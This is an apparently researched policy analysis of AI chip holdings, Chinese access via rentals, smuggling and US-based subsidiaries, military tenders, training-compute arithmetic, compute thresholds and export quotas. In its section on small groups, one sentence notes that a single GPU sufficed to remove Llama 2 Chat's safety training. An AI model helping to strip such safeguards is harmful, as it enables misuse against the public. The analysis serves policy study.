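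Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo OpenAI wrote for investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. OpenAI had an obvious motive to make its rival look small, but Anthropic's reported spending suggests an even lower figure. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, while the memo gives it about 75% as much power. Two things could explain the gap: Anthropic may have grown fastest late in the year, and it rents many of Amazon's and Google's own chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. The total can't be very low, because a single Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, had the equivalent of about 470,000 Nvidia H100s.

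Google and Meta own their chips, so the difficulty is working out how much each gives to its AI laboratory. For Google DeepMind, the calculation is:

DeepMind's use = chips Google owned × share in operation × DeepMind's share = 4.98 million × 69% × 46% ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Epoch AI's estimate that DeepMind's models used 46% of Google's machine-learning capacity is largely a judgement. Google's finance chief said that about half of that capacity served the cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest. Meta discloses even less about how it divides capacity between its laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI calls its estimate for Meta "vibe-sy".

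What counts as use is also debatable. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on some chips for its own customers, but OpenAI can't switch those chips to research. Counting them as OpenAI's could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

The median estimates for the five developers, none of which is Chinese, add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's working AI chips if 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, or 51% if only 12 million were. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the five developers' combined share at probably under half. The rest goes to recommendation systems, smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics, though Epoch AI doesn't fully break down this remainder.

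A chip's user can also change without the chip moving or changing owner. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, which has a capacity of about 300,000 H100e.

### Renting chips across a border

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Blackwell chips could rent them abroad. According to Morales, one start-up, INF Tech, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwells in 32 racks in Indonesia. INF told the Wall Street Journal that it complied with US controls and did no research with military applications. The chief executive of Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, said Chinese and American customers go through the same checks.

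The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November closed much of this route. Its licence requirement depends on whether the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, according to Morrison Foerster. INF's racks held roughly 5,800 H100e, more than seven times the rule's threshold. Overseas data centres serving companies from such countries, including Russia and Iran, must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

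Sellers have restricted Chinese access more than the law requires. A few weeks before the rule, Nvidia told overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. After the rule, some sellers refused to supply any cloud company that would rent to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report based on two unnamed people and cited by Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips went up for sale, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese customers, and B300 rental prices fell about 7% in a month. Both look like effects of losing Chinese customers, though one month of prices is weak evidence.

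The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company can still lawfully rent Nvidia's best chips there. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from US data centres. ByteDance, the Chinese company that founded TikTok, apparently accounts for most of that. The Center expects ByteDance to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

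Sixty thousand Blackwells are about 150,000 H100e. If that is most of a 13% share, Chinese companies have remote access to at least 1.15 million H100e, about as much as they lawfully owned at the end of 2025. The ByteDance range is so wide that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of several. Some of ByteDance's rented chips may also be unrelated to Chinese AI development, since the company still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business.

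Chinese companies probably prefer to rent chips outside the US because American intelligence agencies can collect more information inside it, according to an analysis that Rogelberg cites from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. This is a reason for Washington to tolerate some rentals at home. Chips can compute the same things whether a company rents or possesses them, and Jensen Huang told senators in December that there is "largely no difference" between remote use and possession. But renting leaves records with a cloud company, which American investigators can question and which can close the customer's account. Nobody can switch off a smuggled server in Shenzhen.

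### Making cloud companies identify their customers

Those records are only useful if the cloud company knows who its customers are. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained certain powerful AI models. Congress was still discussing a much weaker measure in June 2026, which suggests that the proposal had not become binding. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department.

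Another bill, from Representative Michael Lawler, would extend export controls to remote access. It has passed the House but had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November. A later administration would find a law harder to withdraw than a BIS rule, and Lawler's bill could cover rentals inside the United States, depending on how Congress words it.

Even a strict identity check wouldn't show a cloud company what its customers use the chips for. The company can record who opened an account, who paid, how many chips the customer used and for how long. If a customer runs 5,000 chips steadily for two months, it is probably training a model, but the records wouldn't show whether the model writes advertisements or controls drones. The company might find out by inspecting the customer's data, but honest customers pay for privacy, and many would leave a provider that did this.

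Resale makes it uncertain who is using the chips. If a Singaporean company rents 5,000 chips and sublets them to a laboratory in Beijing, the account is in the Singaporean company's name. The data centre's operator learns about the laboratory only if the company discloses it or investigators ask. The November rule requires data centres to identify the end user, but a customer who lies leaves the same kind of paperwork as an honest one.

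### Chinese-owned buyers in California

Chinese companies can also own American businesses that buy the chips. Josh Boswell's CBS News investigation, *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (25 November 2026), found at least two such Nvidia customers. CBS drew on corporate filings, court records and Nvidia's business relationships since 2023, and Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026) summarises the details.

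One of the companies is RiCloud AI in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen, and Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a university run by the Chinese military. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later became a preferred partner, which gives it priority access to the most advanced chips. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. The servers hold eight chips each, for a total of 2,400 chips, equivalent to about 6,000 H100s.

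The lease fits the pattern in the smuggling cases, where a company with no obvious need for AI chips obtains many of them. It isn't proof of wrongdoing, because companies change business and a lessee may have ordinary customers. But Nvidia's filings count its sales to RiCloud as domestic, so anyone relying on those filings would see an American buyer but not the Shenzhen parent or the Taiwanese lessee.

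The other company, Aivres, used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent. The US put the parent on a trade blacklist in March 2023, but Aivres itself isn't on the list. Asia Times reports that BIS issued a rule in September 2025 extending such restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by a listed firm. By then, Inspur's stake in Aivres was only 33%, according to the Wall Street Journal.

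Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to a New York Times analysis cited by CBS. About $3 billion of this was computers containing Blackwell chips. That is more than the alleged Super Micro scheme involved, but the exports are not themselves evidence of a crime, since many buyers in the region didn't need a licence for most of that period. The trade records show where Aivres sent the computers but don't identify who used them.

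On 4 December, CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) described a similar case in Southeast Asia, where one of Nvidia's "core strategic partners" is partly owned by the Chinese government and works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. These links raise the possibility of military use, but a business relationship doesn't show that a blacklisted partner used the chips.

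### What Chinese military tenders show

The most direct public evidence of military demand comes from the purchasing notices of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records for WireScreen, a software platform. Costello traced a network of 374 companies, including military units, defence universities, state-owned enterprises, shell companies and commercial middlemen. Many notices openly named Nvidia products, including the A100, H100, A800 and H800.

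The notices in the study show units and institutes, including some involved in cyber warfare, asking for American technology by name. This undermines one of Nvidia's standard arguments. Jensen Huang had said that the Chinese military would avoid American technology, just as the US military distrusts Chinese equipment.

The 3,800 tender records are much weaker evidence of how many chips the military obtained than of its intent to buy them. The buyer may cancel a tender, no supplier may come forward, or the winner may deliver something else. The records also can't be treated as a count of banned-chip purchases. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) notes that they cover six years, so the earliest predate the October 2022 controls. The A800 and H800 remained legal for ordinary Chinese buyers for another year.

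The records also undercount purchases for other reasons. Costello found that sellers often hid American chips inside servers described as "domestic", so a search for Nvidia's name could miss them. Military buyers also bought computing time from service companies, under contracts that need not mention chips. The most secret purchases presumably never appear in public notices.

Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo replied that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the documents mention, according to Tom's Hardware. This is a good argument against the idea that the PLA is using these purchases to build a rival to the largest American models. The purchases could still matter, because running a trained model, or training a small one to recognise ships in photographs, takes far fewer chips.

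C4ADS traced 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and research institutes. They cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, a believable price for an H100. C4ADS reports that most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the buyers used their academic status to justify the imports. But universities with defence ties also do civilian work, such as teaching and medical research, so their purchases are weaker evidence of military use than a notice from an army unit.

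The Wire China used WireScreen's data to count contracts between Nvidia's Chinese partners and sensitive buyers. It excluded universities and counted only blacklisted organisations, subsidiaries of sanctioned defence contractors, and purchasers whose names the authorities had concealed. A concealed name usually indicates a sensitive state body, but readers can't check which one.

Loan records show that an arm of AVIC, the state aviation and defence group, financed 128 servers worth $57 million at a Shanghai data centre, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation. The customer was Century Litong, a commercial cloud company, so the deal isn't evidence that the military used the servers.

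The records don't prove that the servers held banned chips either, though one entry suggests they might have. It lists 1,024 processors with a combined speed of 989 petaFLOPs, or about 966 teraFLOPs each, which is close to Nvidia's rating of 989 teraFLOPs for an H100 doing 16-bit calculations. But the H800 has the same rating, and Century Litong could have bought chips that entered China lawfully before October 2023.

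### DeepSeek and Moonshot

A House committee concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of a widely used family of open-weight models, had trained on restricted Nvidia chips. Later claims concern Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which it has never been allowed to sell in China. The Information reported in December 2025, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop its next model. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate the smuggling described but pursued any tip it received. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a forthcoming model on Blackwells. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek didn't respond.

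The official may have had good intelligence, but the public has seen none of it, and both reports rely on unnamed sources. The claim is also hard to test, because a finished model is a file of numbers from which outsiders can't normally tell which chips trained it. Even proof that DeepSeek used Blackwells would not by itself prove smuggling, since it could have used them lawfully through a foreign data centre before the November rule. The accusation is plausible, given how many restricted chips have reached China, but unproven.

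Financing documents that Moonshot disputes describe a contract to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). That would be 256 chips, or about 640 H100e. Even if the documents are accurate, they show only a contract, not which models Moonshot ran on the servers.

After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, BIS confirmed that it was formally investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had access to advanced American chips, Schwartz reported for The Information. BIS can demand records from American suppliers, so it may be able to answer the question better than journalists. But the disputed servers are few compared with those available legally, since ByteDance's estimated rentals in the United States are more than 200 times as large.

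### Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal groups

There is almost no public information about users outside China. TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* (2026) describes US court cases about Nvidia chips and other restricted technology allegedly going to China and Russia, but this doesn't establish that AI chips, rather than other electronics, reached Russia. There is no solid public evidence that Iran, North Korea or any criminal group has obtained AI chips in large numbers or rented a large cluster of them.

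This is only weak reassurance, because researchers have spent years searching Chinese tenders, loan registries and shopping sites, but nobody has published a comparable search for the other three countries. Criminals don't publish tenders, and they could rent a few chips under a false name or take over someone else's cloud account. The provider's log would then show an apparently legitimate customer.

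Many people who might misuse AI wouldn't need their own chips. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot to write malicious software relies on chips that the AI company owns or rents, and no register, customs record or satellite image connects that person to those chips. If the AI company rents the chips, the cloud company sees only its account, so any record of the misuse is in the AI company's logs.

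## How much misuse a given number of chips allows

A chip count shows how much computing someone could do. To judge the risk of misuse, an analyst also has to work out which AI models that computing could train or run, what harm those models could do, and whether the holder of the chips wants to cause that harm. Estimating the size of a possible training run is mostly arithmetic, but there is much less evidence about harm. Investigators have to infer intent from other evidence, such as private messages or the notices in which Chinese military units asked for Nvidia chips by name.

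### From chips to a training run

The arithmetic for training is:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 1,000 chips 10²⁶ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years. The same run takes 100,000 chips about a month.

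Better methods keep reducing the amount of calculation required. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. After two years at that rate, a model as good as today's 10²⁶ model would take a thirty-sixth of the compute:

| H100s | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for an equally capable model two years later |
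|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 years | 2.2 years |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 80 days |
| 5,000 | 19 months | 16 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 19 hours |

The eight-year figure is therefore misleading. If the sixfold rate holds, the owner of 1,000 chips should wait about 18 months for better methods and then start a run that takes less than seven months, so the model would be ready in about two years. Having only 1,000 chips delays a model of this standard but doesn't prevent it. By the time it is ready, the leading developers will have something better.

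The 40% assumption depends on fast connections between the chips, which usually requires them all to be on one site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that advances in distributed training could let several groups of around 5,000 chips carry out a large training run together. If the slower connections between groups did not reduce performance, ten such groups would finish 10²⁶ operations in two months. The report concludes that when a state is suspected of cheating, inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

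### What leading models take

According to Our World in Data, the largest training run in Epoch AI's database is the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. On the assumptions above, 100,000 H100s would need about nine months to complete it. The database has no estimate of training operations for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones.

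In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some leading models take much less computing power to train. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

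The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's strongest models, such as Fable, may have used more. Nesov had previously guessed that the company's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure, he halved the number of H100s that estimate implied. Outside estimates for other secretive developers could be just as far off.

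Anthropic had access to about 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would have taken two and a half days on all of them. Final training runs can therefore use a small share of a developer's computing power, with the rest going to serving customers or running experiments to find which methods work.

This makes both large and small chip counts harder to interpret. A company with a million chips may not be training anything larger than a company with 100,000. Somebody with just enough chips for one run has none left for experiments, so they would need to copy a known method or get lucky. By the same arithmetic, the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips could do 10²⁶ operations in under five days if they were all in one cluster. Scarce chips probably limit Chinese developers' experiments and services more than they limit any single run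 of this size.

### How solid is "sixfold a year"?

Ho and colleagues combined results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) to put 179 models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

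The estimate of k comes from just twelve models in three Llama families, and small changes in k have a large effect because it is in the exponent. The full range is from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. For the owner of 1,000 chips, two years of progress could therefore leave the training time at eight years or cut it to about a day. A second calculation, which follows the best methods instead of the most capable models, gives a ninefold improvement a year, with a range of 3 to 40. Two years of ninefold improvement would cut the training time to 36 days.

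Older evidence points to a slower rate. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. After two years of progress at that rate, our owner would still need a run of 2.7 years. But the study covered image classifiers at a time when the field was much smaller, so the newer figure is probably the better guide to language models.

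Even if sixfold is right for the leading companies, it may be too high for a small group. Davidson (2026) says in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little, or even do harm, in small training runs but help more as runs grow. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one technique saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test how much scale matters. Small groups also can't use methods that companies keep secret.

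On the other hand, a small group can take shortcuts such as distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because training compute alone doesn't capture what went into them. A group that uses distillation could therefore catch up faster than the estimate suggests.

By their figures, someone with a fixed chip supply could use better methods to raise their models' capability by about 0.3 points a year on the paper's scale. The frontier rose by 0.55 points a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. An actor cut off from new chips would therefore fall further behind every year, but would still improve by that much about every two years. This means that restricting chips serves the aim of export controls, keeping a rival behind, fairly well, but is much less useful for keeping a particular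 dangerous ability out of reach.

For that reason, backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure undermines proposals to control AI through its chips. One of these, Plan A, calls for publishing improvements in training methods, on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, publication helps people nobody is monitoring. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. If a model needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10²⁶ operations, which requires many chips. Nesov is right for now, but if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threefold gain takes only about seven months.

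### Compute as a signal of risk

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler make a careful case for using training compute to decide which models deserve attention. They argue that compute is easy to calculate and that developers can estimate it before training starts, so a regulator can ask for precautions, such as better security, in advance. Cloud companies can check it without seeing the customer's code or data. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a rule based on it mostly doesn't affect universities and small firms. A developer can't easily get under the limit by using less compute, because with the same methods the model would be worse.

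Compute affects risk only indirectly. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Lower loss tends to come with more capability, which can make misuse more dangerous. Researchers have measured in detail how compute affects loss, but capability is harder to predict from loss because some abilities appear suddenly and performance on a few tasks gets worse as models get larger. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, how well society can defend itself, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

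Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of the three relations had a correlation of 0.8 and their errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Compute would then explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute was a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the purpose of a threshold. They want to use it only as an initial filter to select models for closer examination. Tests of each selected model would then determine which safeguards it needs. The European Union similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess risks, but reaching that number doesn't mean that a platform is harmful.

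Treating compute as a filter answers the complaint that it is crude, since a filter can be crude, but is a weaker answer to the complaint that it could become outdated. An outdated filter might miss dangerous models, which is worse than wasting money by flagging too many harmless ones. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. They recommended counting only the compute used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later training usually took about 1% as much.

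Since then developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. According to Kaplan, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026), large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. Counting only pre-training would now miss much of what makes a model capable. Even in 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. At those rates, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ could perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷.

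Some researchers would therefore replace compute with loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan calls loss "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute". But a developer can make its loss look worse without weakening the final model, and a limit on loss would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. Outside observers also can't use loss in place of a chip count, because only the developer knows the loss, whereas a satellite can photograph a data centre's cooling units.

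### Where to draw the line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. According to Ansari, the order also covered clusters that had fast networks and could do more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which works out at about 100,000 H100s. By the sixfold rule, a cluster of 2,800 chips could do the equivalent work two years later without anyone having to report it.

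Ansari also points out that these rules rely on companies to report their own compute and include no independent technical check. A developer could stay under a limit by distilling a stronger model, fine-tuning an existing one (training it further for a new purpose), or splitting a training run among several cloud companies. Cloud companies could help with checks. One classifier identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

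Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ operations as the American threshold for regulating large developers' models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, outside the rules. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he thinks its training is more efficient. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it could raise smaller developers' costs and so favour the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). EconoTimes adds that the threshold is about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Anthropic's disclosure four days after Sacks spoke made that comparison look less persuasive, since some leading models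 are much closer to the threshold.

Any fixed threshold for training compute will become outdated, but people disagree about whether to lower or raise it. To keep covering models of the same capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold sixfold a year, so Anthropic's tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress. Yet the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators must either deal with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

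A regulator should raise the limit to monitor frontier models but lower it to stop a particular kind of misuse. Lowering it soon becomes impractical. If the computing power needed for that misuse falls sixfold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop below 5 × 10²³ after three years, and the US government would be regulating training runs that a start-up could pay for with a small grant.

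### A government, an army and a small group

The usefulness of a chip count depends mostly on how much compute the misuse needs. The table applies the earlier assumptions to four sizes of training run and uses Heim and Koessler's 2024 rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they call optimistic:

| Training run | Operations | H100s needed to finish in 30 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
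| GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI's estimate) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 907,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Limit in the 2023 American order | 10²⁶ | 96,000 | $125 million |
| Limit in the EU's AI Act | 10²⁵ | 9,600 | $12.5 million |
| AlphaFold 2 (protein shapes) | under 10²³ | under 100 | under $125,000 |

Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $70 million, which implies that each chip does nearly twice as much work per hour. Neither figure includes the cost of staff or experiments.

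Chip counts help show whether a government could train a frontier model. A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra would take about 74 years on 1,000 H100s and less than a month on a million. That difference is far larger than any plausible error in a satellite estimate or customs record. The count still gives only an upper limit, because a country may use its chips for other work, such as recommending videos. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers could be using a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, which would make total chip numbers a better guide to what they can build.

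Chip counts also help estimate how many AI agents a government could run, for instance to search for weaknesses in other countries' computer networks. The government could avoid training a model by using an open-weight or stolen one, but each agent needs computing power while it works, so the number of chips limits how many agents can run at once. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, and an analyst using last year's ratio would underestimate the number of agents a government could run by almost half.

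A chip count is much less useful for judging a military that trains narrow systems. One server with eight H100s does about 2 × 10²¹ operations a week. The 56 chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and institutes could complete a training run the size of AlphaFold 2's in under two months. A model that spots ships also needs few chips, and the 44-fold efficiency gain that Hernandez and Brown measured was in image recognition. Once an army has a few hundred chips, its progress probably depends more on its photographs, engineers and weapons than on getting a few hundred more chips. Counts might show how widely it could use such systems, but many of the systems will run on ordinary processors inside drones or missiles, and nobody counts those processors as AI chips.

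Chip counts are nearly useless for judging the misuse risk from small groups. People who misuse a commercial chatbot need no chips of their own, and one GPU was enough to remove Llama 2 Chat's safety training. A training run the size of AlphaFold 2's would need fewer than 100 H100s for a month. Renting them would cost less than a flat in most capital cities, and the customer would look like any small company. AlphaFold 2 is a scientific tool, not a weapon, and the comparison shows only that an important biological model need not be large. A group planning a biological attack would also need suitable data, scientific skill and a laboratory, and investigators are more likely to notice it buying materials than renting chips.

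Chip counts matter indirectly for small groups, because someone with many chips has to train a powerful open-weight model before anyone can download it. Knowing which developers have enough chips, and which of them publish their models, gives some warning of what will be available to everyone a year or two later. Export controls might delay the release of such a model, but once it is published, withholding chips does little to stop a small group from using it.

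### Do chip counts predict misuse?

A direct test would record how many chips various countries, companies and groups had, then check whether those with more chips went on to misuse AI more often or more seriously. Heim and Koessler don't attempt this, and neither do Ho and colleagues, whose results cover only benchmark scores. Heim and Koessler support the link between compute and capability with measurements, but rely mostly on argument for the link between capability and harm. They say the data don't exist to tell whether failures of more capable models do more harm overall, because people rely on the models more, or less harm, because the models fail less often.

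A test would also be hard to interpret. Only a few states could build frontier models, far too few for statistical analysis, and governments hide their worst uses of AI. Among companies, the largest owners of chips would probably have the most misuse on record because they have the most customers and the best logs. That correlation would be real, but it would not show what the owners intended. Small groups would have hardly any chips to count.

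Researchers could more easily test each step separately. They could first give models trained with different amounts of compute the same tests of dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers, to see how well compute predicts the scores. They could then use records from AI companies and the police to check whether real attackers who used the higher-scoring models did more damage. Anthropic's disclosure is an informal version of the first test, and compute predicted capability rather poorly. Some of the year's most capable models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra took more than 9 × 10²⁶.

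## Export licences and quotas as a way to allocate chips

When BIS refuses a licence for a scarce chip, another buyer usually gets the chip. Export rules therefore help determine who receives chips as well as who doesn't, and since January 2025 two American administrations have used them for both purposes. They have tried a quota for most countries, deals with individual governments, sales to China on condition of a payment, and a licence requirement that exempts American companies.

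Several of these rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing a TPP limit by 15,800 gives the equivalent number of H100s.

### A quota for most countries

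The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious of these designs. BIS wanted to keep the most advanced AI away from malicious actors while letting buyers who accepted security conditions have large clusters, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. The rule put the United States and 18 partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, in a top tier with almost no limits. China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries were in the bottom tier and could expect refusal. Everyone else was in the middle, where a buyer had four ways to get chips:

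| Route | Limit, in H100s | What BIS would have needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | about 1,700 a year for each buyer | whether several buyers were really one |
| Country quota | about 50,000 for each country, 2025 to 2027 | how many chips had arrived in the country |
| Trusted national company | about 320,000 for each company in a country by the end of 2027 | who owned the company and how it guarded its chips |
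| Trusted global company | 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one middle-tier country | the company's total, and where all of it was |

The last status was open only to companies based in the top tier. They had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power there, and American companies had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 in the middle tier, including up to 70,000 in Malaysia, but would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

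The small-order route looks like the weakest part of the quota system, because these orders didn't count towards the quota. Thirty shell companies ordering 1,700 chips each could have brought in 51,000, as many as the quota allowed for a whole country. The quotas would also have been hard to check within the European Union, where ten members were in the top tier and 17 were in the middle. A server sent from Germany to Poland doesn't pass through customs, so no customs entry would have recorded its arrival.

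Middle-tier governments objected that the country quota was the same for India, with 1.4 billion people, as for Malta, with about half a million. The European Commission protested that the rule treated some EU members as less trustworthy than others. Morrison Foerster also reports objections from the chip industry and other American partners.

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. So nobody knows whether BIS could have kept count, though it had very few officers abroad.

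Dropping the rule also had drawbacks. It left ordinary companies in countries such as Malaysia free to buy without a licence, and it caused the dispute over whether Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries still needed one. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that this licensing gap lasted 18 months and that Trump administration officials disputed whether it had existed. If the Diffusion Rule caused the gap, it can't have lasted that long, because BIS issued its clarification less than 17 months after publishing the rule.

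### Deals with Gulf states

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with one government at a time. BIS had required licences for advanced chips going to the Gulf since 2023, so the administration could offer licences in these negotiations. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the region, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 GW. Press reports described a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there.

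The first large approvals for local companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. At about 2.5 H100s per chip, that is about 88,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) for each company. The Diffusion Rule's basic quota would have allowed all ordinary buyers in either country a combined 50,000 H100e over three years, although G42 and Humain could have applied for trusted status and more chips.

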